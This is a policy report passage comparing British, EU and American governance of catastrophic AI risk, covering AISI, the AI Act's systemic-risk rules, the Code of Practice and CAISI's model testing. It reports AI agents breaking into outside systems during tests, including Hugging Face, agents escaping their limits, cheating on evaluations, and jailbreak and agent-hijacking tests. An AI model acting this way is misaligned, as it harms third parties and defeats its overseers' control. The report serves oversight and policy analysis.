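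AISI was running an international Alignment Project for research against misalignment, a danger that can arise without a malicious user, so the security institute had not confined its work to hostile users. It had also published a report on trends in frontier AI, a study of persuasion by AI in the journal *Science*, and ten papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

These figures measure effort and don't show whether testing thirty models uncovered any hazards. Ministers gave no example of a company that had delayed or changed a release because of what AISI found. They also named no particular danger, writing only that the institute was tracking how "capabilities and risks are evolving".

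In the progress report, ministers claimed to have met 38 of the plan's 50 actions, but they did not mention the consultation on frontier legislation or the statutory footing that they had promised for spring 2025. On regulation, they described sandboxes, which are supervised trials, including a proposed "AI Growth Lab" for products that current rules hinder. The lab resembles the licensing body that Clifford had suggested in recommendation 28. The government had therefore funded the research half of recommendation 23, but its report left out the legal half.

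Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the general approach to a parliamentary committee. According to a transcript published by UK Parliament, he said that Britain would capture the opportunity of AI only if people adopted it with trust, and that ministers had to treat adoption together with "trust, security and safety". The argument has helped AISI because it gives a finance ministry a reason to fund safety research from a budget meant for growth. But people may trust and use a model that is unsafe in ways they cannot see, and a catastrophe that has not yet happened does not slow sales, so a programme that existed only to encourage adoption would have little reason to look for such dangers.

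### The bill that did not arrive

In April 2026 an MP asked whether the government should require independent safety assessments before anyone developed AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan replied that the "vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use", and that AISI's role was to build evidence for government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Under this approach, for example, a medical regulator oversees medical AI and a financial regulator oversees financial AI. This suits ordinary products but fits frontier models badly, because a dangerous capability can emerge in training, before the model has any users. The phrase "vast majority" allowed for exceptions, but Narayan did not describe any.

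In June a peer told the House of Lords that the Ada Lovelace Institute had called the government's approach chronically insufficient and "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and on 21 July the government announced that it was abolishing DSIT, the ministry that had made these promises, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). According to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, AI strategy and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, and the government set up an AI Taskforce to "unlock the opportunities" of the technology. The move brought AISI closer to the centre of power. Ministers could transfer it by announcement because it had no statutory basis. AISI's official page describes its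 mission, which is broader than its name suggests, as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI" and developing and testing ways to reduce them.

Events in the autumn showed the weakness of relying on goodwill for access to models. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, press reports in September said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. On 12 October Narayan said testing of the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, was under way, and conceded that a country dependent on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence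 of any outcome".

The episode supports Clifford's case for national champions better than anything in his plan. It also supports passing a law, but only to a limited extent, because Parliament can require a company to hand over a model it sells in Britain but cannot easily compel an American company to defy its own government.

Pressure for legislation came from several directions, and the proposals differed. On 14 September the parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* reported that the committee wanted a new law with stricter duties for higher-risk systems and an independent regulator able to impose penalties. Its chair, Alex Sobel, criticised a wait-and-see approach. But the committee's main concerns were discrimination, privacy and people's ability to obtain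 a remedy, so its AI law would not be the frontier bill that ministers had promised in 2025. A government update on AI published the same month listed no frontier bill. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) told a different committee only that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

By October the government could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Instead of introducing a frontier bill, ministers turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and tightens security rules for essential services. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that Narayan, in his speech of 12 October, announced amendments to help protect organisations from "loss-of-control"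 risks and to cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. He also asked AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre to help develop ways of containing AI agents that escape their limits. By then, several companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during testing.

"We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in the same speech. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the announcement for containing no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. Even the duty to report incidents might fall only on operators of essential services, not AI companies.

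One amendment may go much further. A comment piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), described a new clause that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If that account is right and the clause is passed, cybersecurity legislation will give ministers much of what a frontier bill could have. The account rests on that one article, and Parliament had not passed the bill by the end of November.

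MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reviewed the position on 18 November. Their *Guardrails for growth* (2026) states that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". It praises AISI but lists ten gaps around it, including the lack of any legal power to obtain a model, make companies report incidents or stop a release. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the remedy as an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. The separation would address Clifford's worry, because companies could keep sharing information with AISI's scientists while another body enforced the rules.

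Twelve days later the prime minister spoke about losing control of AI. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), had told him that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their warning that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and their admission that they "remain highly uncertain". Burnham read their conclusion to a committee of MPs on 30 November. In the press release that followed, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he said that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

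That describes the danger far more plainly than Clifford or Kyle did in the plan, and it names the system as the source. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on human control, openness about risks and independent checks when Britain chairs the group in 2027. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier models, for cyber defence and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. He *asked* AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluations. The only bill he promised to pass was on cybersecurity, and Downing Street's list of measures did not include a statutory footing for AISI.

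## The EU plan: risk left to the AI Act

At the end of November 2026 Britain still had no law on frontier models. The EU had adopted one, the AI Act, in June 2024, ten months before the Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan. The Commission could therefore write almost nothing about dangerous models in the plan and point to the Act instead. Whether that is a good answer depends on the Act itself and on what officials have done with it since.

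### Seven uses of "risk"

The European Commission uses "risk" seven times in the plan's text and footnotes. One use is in the "derisking" of private investment in gigafactories, and five are AI Act terms, "risk-based" once and "high-risk" four times. The Commission names a hazard of its own only once, when it warns that "excessive dependence on non-EU infrastructure may bring economic security risks". European users get much of their computing through the cloud, from data centres controlled by owners in other parts of the world.

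The harm here is economic, and the cause is foreign control of equipment that Europe needs. The Commission doesn't estimate the size of the risk, but it sets itself a deadline for proposing a Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to secure European capacity for the most critical uses. A sudden loss of cloud services could stop hospitals or power companies from operating, so this risk is close to the failure of critical systems. But AI would be one of the services Europe lost, rather than the cause of the harm.

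The plan mentions AGI twice, both times to argue for spending and without a warning. The first mention is part of the case for Europe acquiring far more processors, and the second is part of the case for helping companies grow by using public funds to draw in private money. Just before the first mention, the Commission observes that over the previous two years models have gone from processing text to reasoning and "agentic behaviour", and it expects the trend to continue.

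*Recital 110*, one of the AI Act's explanatory paragraphs, had already listed the same trends as sources of danger. It states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and that its autonomy and access to tools also influence them. Commission officials did not need to write their own warning. One sentence noting that these rules would cover models trained in gigafactories would have been enough, and useful to investors, who will have to pay for compliance.

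### The wrong "only"

The plan describes how the Act works only once, in its chapter on regulation. The European Commission writes there that the Act follows a risk-based approach, "imposing requirements only on high-risk AI applications". If that were true, the Commission would have left catastrophic risk to a law that hardly covers it.

"High-risk" is a legal category based on what an AI system is used for. It covers safety parts of regulated products such as medical devices, and systems for certain listed purposes, including hiring, marking exams and running the water or electricity supply. The power of the underlying model doesn't matter, so a simple program that sorts job applications may well be "high-risk" while a model that could coach an amateur through growing a dangerous virus is not.

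The Act reaches well beyond this category, so the word "only" is wrong. Article 5 bans some practices, such as certain kinds of harmful manipulation. Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and to mark synthetic images and text. Articles 51 to 55 set duties for developers of general-purpose models. The heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk arising from the most capable models.

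The Commission's officials knew all this, because two pages later, in footnote 54, they list separate starting dates for the prohibitions, the rules on general-purpose models and the transparency duties. The footnote itself contains a mistake, that the prohibitions "started to apply on 2 February 2026", which was ten months after the plan came out. DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives the correct date, 2 February 2025. The mistake changed nothing for companies, since the law prevails over a footnote. But the footnote is the only place in the plan where the Commission mentions that general-purpose models are subject to rules, and the phrase "systemic risk" appears nowhere in the document.

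A charitable explanation is that the Commission was writing for companies worried about red tape. In the same paragraph it calls safe, high-quality AI "a selling point for European providers", much as Clifford presented safety as a British strength. The phrase "only on high-risk AI applications" is a tolerable simplification for a startup that makes scheduling software, but it badly misinforms anyone who wants to know whether the EU regulates frontier models.

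The chapter's other indirect reference to catastrophic risk is its mention of the Code of Practice on general-purpose AI. The Commission lists the Code with technical standards among the instruments through which it "facilitates compliance", and companies can indeed use the Code to show that they meet their legal duties. But the experts writing it were by then on their third draft, which dealt with biological weapons and loss of control. The plan does not mention this, so a reader would take the Code for an administrative aid.

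### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk through "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as the technology improves. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model is so widely available or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale, for example through the many products that other firms build on the model.

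Because capabilities are hard to measure, the legislators added a presumption in Article 51 that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations such as multiplications) to train it. Outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, are about twice that threshold.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In deciding, it weighs factors such as the model's autonomy, the tools the model can use and the number of businesses that have access to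 it.

Counting operations is useful because a developer can estimate the number before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. But the count measures the computing used in training rather than the model's ability. Engineers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing, so a model below the threshold in 2026 may be more dangerous than one above it in 2023. The Commission's power to designate models is meant to address this, but it only helps if the Commission notices the model in time.

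The plan does not mention that a gigafactory used as the Commission intends would produce models that the law presumes to carry systemic risk. A leading AI processor of 2023 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a gigafactory's 100,000 processors, running at full speed, would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in little more than a day. Real training runs are less efficient and would take several days.

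Article 55 gives the developers of such models four duties. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. They must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises the Act. They must also protect the model and the equipment it runs on against cyberattack. Publishing a model under an open licence does not remove these duties, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an account of the Act's first months of enforcement.

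### The harms in recital 110

Article 55 does not list the risks that companies must look for. The best guide in the Act is recital 110. Recitals create no duties, but courts and officials use them to interpret the articles.

The recital first lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and serious consequences for public health and safety, which together come close to catastrophic risk as this report uses the term. It then lists the risks that "international approaches" have identified so far: intentional misuse, the Bletchley Declaration's "unintended issues of control", chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

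The legislators thus attribute the risk to both users and models. They are also more definite about its scale than most governments have been. They describe an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". They do not mention extinction or give a death toll, but unlike the word "catastrophic", "an entire city" gives readers a scale they can picture.

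The recital is too broad. The same sentence covers bias, privacy and disinformation, so a company could conceivably produce a long systemic-risk assessment that covers offensive language thoroughly but barely addresses pathogens. The Act doesn't rank these harms or set an acceptable level for any of them.

### The Code of Practice

The Code fills much of this gap. Independent experts drafted it, with Yoshua Bengio chairing one of the groups that worked on safety, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk.

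Companies that sign the safety and security chapter agree to examine four specified risks for every such model:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** The model could make it much easier to carry out an attack, or make an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control.** People could become unable to direct, modify or shut down the model reliably. The experts trace this to misalignment, deception, self-replication and similar behaviour.
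- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation.** Someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

Discrimination and privacy are not on this list, although companies must also consider whether a model poses other systemic risks. The experts narrowed the recital to something close to the Bletchley Declaration's paragraph on frontier AI, with manipulation in place of disinformation. Defenders of fundamental rights can fairly object to this, but it makes the EU's rules on catastrophic risk more precise than the recital and far more precise than the Commission's plan.

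Each signatory sets its own limits, in a framework that explains how it judges risks and what level it would find unacceptable. It applies the framework to each model, goes ahead only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable, and reports its reasoning to the AI Office. The practical justification is that developers know their models best and any limit fixed in law would soon be out of date. But a company that has spent a great deal on a model has a strong motive to find the remaining risk acceptable. To counter this, the experts asked for independent outside evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already found safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

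Signing the Code is voluntary. Arab 48 reports that the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. In the summer of 2025 Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta announced that it would not sign, citing legal uncertainty. In August 2025 the Commission judged the Code adequate for meeting the duties in Article 55. A company that does not sign still has all of those duties and must show the Commission another way of meeting them.

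### Whether simplification weakened the duties

In the plan, the Commission promised to look for ways to simplify the AI Act. The next day, Giulia Torchio, an analyst at the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, warned in *A first look at the EU's AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) that simplification could turn into deregulation. Torchio also called the Commission's commitment to enforcement uncertain because the Act would not apply in full for another two years.

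The Commission had written that it should "first gain experience in applying these new horizontal rules" before considering any new AI legislation. Seven months later, on 19 November 2025, its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amendments to those rules. The duties on high-risk systems did not yet apply, so nobody had any experience of them. Officials could reply that postponing a rule is different from adding one, and that the plan had raised the possibility of simplification.

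The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that it took effect three days later and was the first set of formal amendments to the Act. Most of the high-risk duties would have started six days after that. The legislators said they delayed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule.

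| Part of the AI Act | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems, by listed purpose | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| AI that makes intimate images without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
| Models with systemic risk (Articles 51 to 55) | Duties from 2 August 2025 | No change |
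| The Commission's power to approve the Code by a formal act | In the Act | Deleted |

The fourth row matters most. The legislators reopened a large part of the Act, softened the duty to train staff in the use of AI, and moved machinery out of its main high-risk regime, but they did not change the computing threshold or the duties in Article 55. Torchio's warning came true for high-risk systems, where companies gained at least a year to comply, but not for the rules on the most dangerous models.

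One of the two changes that still matter for catastrophic risk is the 16-month delay, to December 2027, of the Act's specific requirements for certain uses of AI, including safety systems for electricity, water and road traffic. A model could cause a disaster there just by failing, without any misalignment or malicious user. General-purpose models are the more novel danger, but an operator could cause a blackout by putting a badly tested system in a control room, even if it isn't a frontier model.

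The other change removes the Commission's power under the original Article 56 to approve a code by a formal act and give it general validity throughout the EU. The legislators reasoned that codes have "limited legal effect" and need no such approval. The Commission can still write common rules itself if it finds the Code inadequate, but it can no longer extend a Code it considers good to companies that refused to sign.

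The Omnibus also strengthens the AI Office, which now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure and border control. For those systems, its officials can enter business premises, copy records, order a company to give access to the system, and impose daily penalties until the company obeys. The legislators added that the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but subject to the ordinary budget procedure, so the clause guarantees no particular sum.

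A company that breaks the Act's new ban on non-consensual sexual images risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). For a developer that neglects its systemic-risk duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. The difference has a legal logic, because the first company has done something forbidden and the second has failed to take a precaution, but that precaution is supposed to prevent far larger harms.

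### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But companies do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

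The AI Office sent its first formal questions within the month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Press reports often mention requests to more than 30 companies. According to Mondaq, these were questions about copyright, sent to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A separate set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included some of the most advanced developers.

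Virkkunen has since spoken about the dangers more openly than the Commission did in the plan. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models had attacked other companies during tests, and some people in the industry were warning that AI might one day wipe out humanity. She said such statements could be part of the marketing, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Taken alone, that remark is the closest a senior EU official has come to denying the danger, but she added that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She thought that the present risks were mostly in cybersecurity, and that biological weapons and terrorist use might follow. Her examples of future harm all involve malicious people, although no user had asked for harm in the attacks that prompted the interview.

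On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, this time about the incidents themselves. In the most serious case, more than 700 agents running on two OpenAI models had together broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports Virkkunen's explanation that the companies had filed incident reports, but officials lacked an overall picture and wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe. Officials had learned of some incidents from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

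The Code's reporting duty has a weakness. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, or two days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, but the reporting period begins only when the company becomes aware of the incident. If an agent escapes from a test and nobody at the company notices, the period does not begin.

Virkkunen also told ECO that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. This overstates the law. Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, but it is the Code that calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions. A company that wants to keep outsiders away from its models could decline to sign the Code and try to satisfy the Commission with tests by its own staff.

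The AI Office is also following hazards that the Commission left out of its plan. At a meeting of the Act's advisory forum on 16 November, the Office presented a review of technical developments that covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Automating AI research means using AI to build better AI, which is related to the risk in the recital of models training other models.

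By the beginning of December, publicly reported enforcement against frontier developers had gone no further than written questions. Virkkunen said the Commission always begins with requests for information and could open investigations later. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92 if the answers are inadequate.

A formal case over the test incidents would raise the difficult legal question of whether Article 55 covers a model that has not been released in the EU. Its duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, but a developer may test a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. According to Arab 48, Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and Article 55 mentions risks that arise during development. A developer could still argue that it has no duties in Europe for a model it has never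 offered there, even if the model has escaped from a test and broken into a European company's servers.

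## The American plan: testing frontier models for national security risks

No federal law like the EU's AI Act requires American developers to test their models for danger. The federal government relies on agreements with them instead. America's AI Action Plan gives this testing three sentences of explanation and four recommended actions, on page 22 of 23, in the pillar on diplomacy and security.

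### Three sentences of explanation

The White House begins by warning that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". Its examples are cyberattacks, the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive (CBRNE) weapons, and "novel security vulnerabilities", which it doesn't explain. The Bletchley signatories had been "especially concerned" about nearly the same fields, cybersecurity and biotechnology. In this sentence, the White House attributes the risk to the AI systems, without mentioning criminals or foreign states or saying who or what would turn the risk into harm.

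The sentence doesn't estimate the scale of harm, though readers already know what a nuclear or biological weapon can do. "May" and "near future" make the warning tentative. The words "such as" leave room for other risks, but Biden's Order 14110 had explicitly listed models that evade human control by deceiving people, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and the White House doesn't list them.

The plan's reason for testing is that America leads in AI, so the White House expects the dangers of American companies' models to offer "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". Foreign developers reach a dangerous capability some time after American companies do, so officials who test an American model today learn what the country will soon have to defend itself against.

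This sentence starts with risks in American models and ends with something that adversaries will "possess". People possess capabilities or weapons, not risks, so the American model becomes an early example of a danger that will come from adversaries. The weapons and cyberattacks are the same ones as before, so the sentence clearly reframes the risk.

The White House calls understanding these risks "as they emerge" vital for "national defense and homeland security". This sentence calls only for understanding, so an agency could comply by writing a classified briefing, and the company could still release the model unchanged.

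Whether the reframing matters depends on what people do after a test. Testers will use the same test to see if a model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, whether they have foreign arsenals or American criminals in mind. But an official who wants a preview of foreign arsenals will pass the result to the armed forces and health agencies, which can stock antidotes, while one who is worried about the model itself will ask the company to fix it or withhold it.

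The preview argument also depends on a delay before adversaries have the same capabilities, and sometimes there is none. A terrorist inside the United States can use an American model on the day it comes out. Anyone abroad can too if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The White House promises a "supportive environment" for such open-weight models in Pillar I and leaves the decision to release them to the developer. It doesn't connect this policy with its worry about what adversaries will possess.

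### Whose models the four actions cover

| Recommended action | Whose models | What the testers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate frontier systems together with their developers | American, in practice | Risks involving CBRNE weapons and cyberattacks |
| Assess adversaries' systems used in the American economy | Foreign, with American ones for comparison | Backdoors, weaknesses, foreign influence, and who is ahead |
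| Recruit leading AI researchers into federal agencies | Not specified | Not applicable |
| Build and maintain national security evaluations | Not specified | Not specified |

The first action matters most for catastrophic risk. It puts the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, in charge of evaluations, with help from agencies that have expertise in CBRNE weapons and cyberattacks. The White House doesn't explicitly limit the evaluations to American models, but CAISI is supposed to work "in partnership with frontier AI developers", and a Chinese company is an unlikely partner. Developers can also refuse to take part. Like the other three actions, this one has no deadline or budget.

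The second action, which is the longest and most specific, is for CAISI to look for "malign foreign influence" and for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours or points of entry that a developer builds into a system. CAISI should also assess how widely Americans use foreign AI and the state of international competition. The action therefore combines the question of whether Chinese software could sabotage a power station, which bears on catastrophic risk, with the separate question of whether Chinese companies are catching up.

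The White House repeats the fourth action word for word in the next passage, on biosecurity. An instruction in Pillar I also belongs with these four. In it, the White House tells CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and to publish the results "as appropriate". "Alignment" here means agreement with a party line and is unrelated to AI misalignment. This is the only place in the plan where the White House tells CAISI to publish its findings on anyone's models.

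### Testing for reliability and adoption

On page 10, also in Pillar I, the White House calls for an "AI evaluations ecosystem" for a different purpose, without naming any danger. It says tests can help to define and measure reliability in regulated industries, and that regulators might eventually use them when they apply existing law. It wants NIST to write guidelines so that federal agencies can test the systems they use, and CAISI to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year. Other actions cover measurement science, a consortium run by NIST, and test sites.

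In this passage, a high score means that a hospital or a ministry can trust the product. The tests on page 22 may instead measure how much a model knows about making a virus more contagious, so a high score there can indicate danger.

Officials have made steady progress on Pillar I. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) reports an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing. CAISI will help GSA assess AI tools before and after agencies start using them, through a shared platform called USAi. In July 2026 NIST announced a platform with exclusive data for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Exclusive data are useful because a model trained on the test questions can score well without having the skill.

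Some of this work also helps with testing dangerous models. For example, NIST has published a paper arguing that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyse their results. Bad statistics would spoil a test of weapons knowledge as easily as a test of farming software. But one small centre has to divide its time between the two kinds of testing.

### From safety institute to CAISI

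The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and gave it new tasks. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes his department's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". A month later, the White House gave national security as its own reason for testing in its plan. The two positions are compatible if Lutnick objected only to the use of national security as a pretext, but his department didn't say which rules it meant.

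The House Science Committee's hearing briefing *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) lists CAISI's six tasks. The centre is the industry's main point of contact with the government for testing and research. It makes voluntary agreements with companies and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It also compares American and adversaries' AI systems, coordinates with other agencies, and helps NIST write guidelines and shape international standards.

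The Commerce Department said CAISI's evaluations should focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", as SSTI reported at the time. The list omits nuclear weapons, probably because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and this task covers only unclassified work. Focusing on demonstrable risks is sensible for a small laboratory because it discourages speculation. But it fits badly with the plan, which includes watching for "unforeseen" risks. The dangers described on page 22 are novel and still to come, so nobody can demonstrate them yet.

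CAISI must also oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and the AI Act is an obvious target. The centre is therefore responsible for both measuring how dangerous American models are and arguing against other countries' rules for them.

In autumn 2026 the centre changed its name again. Trump had decided in September to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name doesn't limit it to studying machines that surpass people. Its official NIST page lists almost the same tasks as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

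The centre's priorities follow the plan's emphasis on foreign rivals. In March, NIST (2026) presented five "focus areas" for CAISI: spreading AI through the American economy, creating favourable conditions for American AI abroad, tracking the competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. The list doesn't mention that CAISI tests American models for their usefulness to people who want to build weapons.

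The centre's staff also seem interested in misalignment, although neither the centre's official tasks nor page 22 of the plan mentions it. Paul Christiano, who used to lead research on model alignment at OpenAI, was the centre's head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The centre's research blog has a post called "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations", and such cheating is a small example of misalignment.

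### Published results on Chinese models

CAISI has carried out the order to publish. NIST described its first evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as a response to the plan, and concluded that those models lagged behind the best American ones. Reports on other Chinese models followed.

| Model and developer | When CAISI tested it | Main finding on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | November 2025 | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American ones |
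| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek | April 2026 | About 8 months behind the frontier |
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | Between 16 June and 8 July 2026 | Overall similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025), and in cyber tasks similar to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers cyber tasks, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematical reasoning. Only the cyber tasks are on the plan's list of dangers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* plots the model's result on a suite of benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) against those of the most capable public models from the United States and China.

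CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) charts models on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and succeeds about 91% of the time. A single scale makes it easy to state a lag in months, but it averages over different abilities, which can hide differences that matter for security. GLM-5.2's overall abilities matched those of an American model released six months earlier, while its cyber abilities matched those of one released only four months earlier.

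CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards against jailbreaking, which means writing prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and agent hijacking, in which someone plants instructions that take over an AI agent. NIST (2026) reported that the model was potentially more robust against both than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. It also noted that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

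These results support the plan's preview argument, since American models do show what Chinese developers will have, though only months ahead. But the results also show that the argument is too narrow. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Four months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, similar cyber abilities were available to criminals as well as to foreign governments.

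### Unpublished results on American models

Much less is public about the tests of American models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a press release of 5 May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships with developers to reflect the plan and Lutnick's instructions. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

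According to the press release, developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what the model can do and therefore what a thief or skilled jailbreaker could get out of it. Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, which goes beyond the unclassified evaluations in CAISI's official list of tasks.

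The number of tests is public, along with the names of some partners and the general method. NIST did not say which models CAISI had tested, how many tests concerned weapons, what the testers found, or whether any company had changed a model as a result. It wrote only that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements". The reports on China include American models for comparison, but those models' scores don't show whether they would help someone build a weapon.

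Some of this secrecy is justified. A detailed account of how a model helped a tester design a pathogen would itself be dangerous, and companies that cooperate voluntarily may stop if the government embarrasses them. But CAISI has described the cyber abilities of Chinese models without giving attackers instructions, and it could do the same for American models. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, did so in December 2024, when it and its British counterpart published results from their joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1.

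Companies publish some information about the tests on a new model in "system cards". According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI in Britain and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found problems and reported them privately, but an outsider can't tell whether it did, found nothing, or was ignored.

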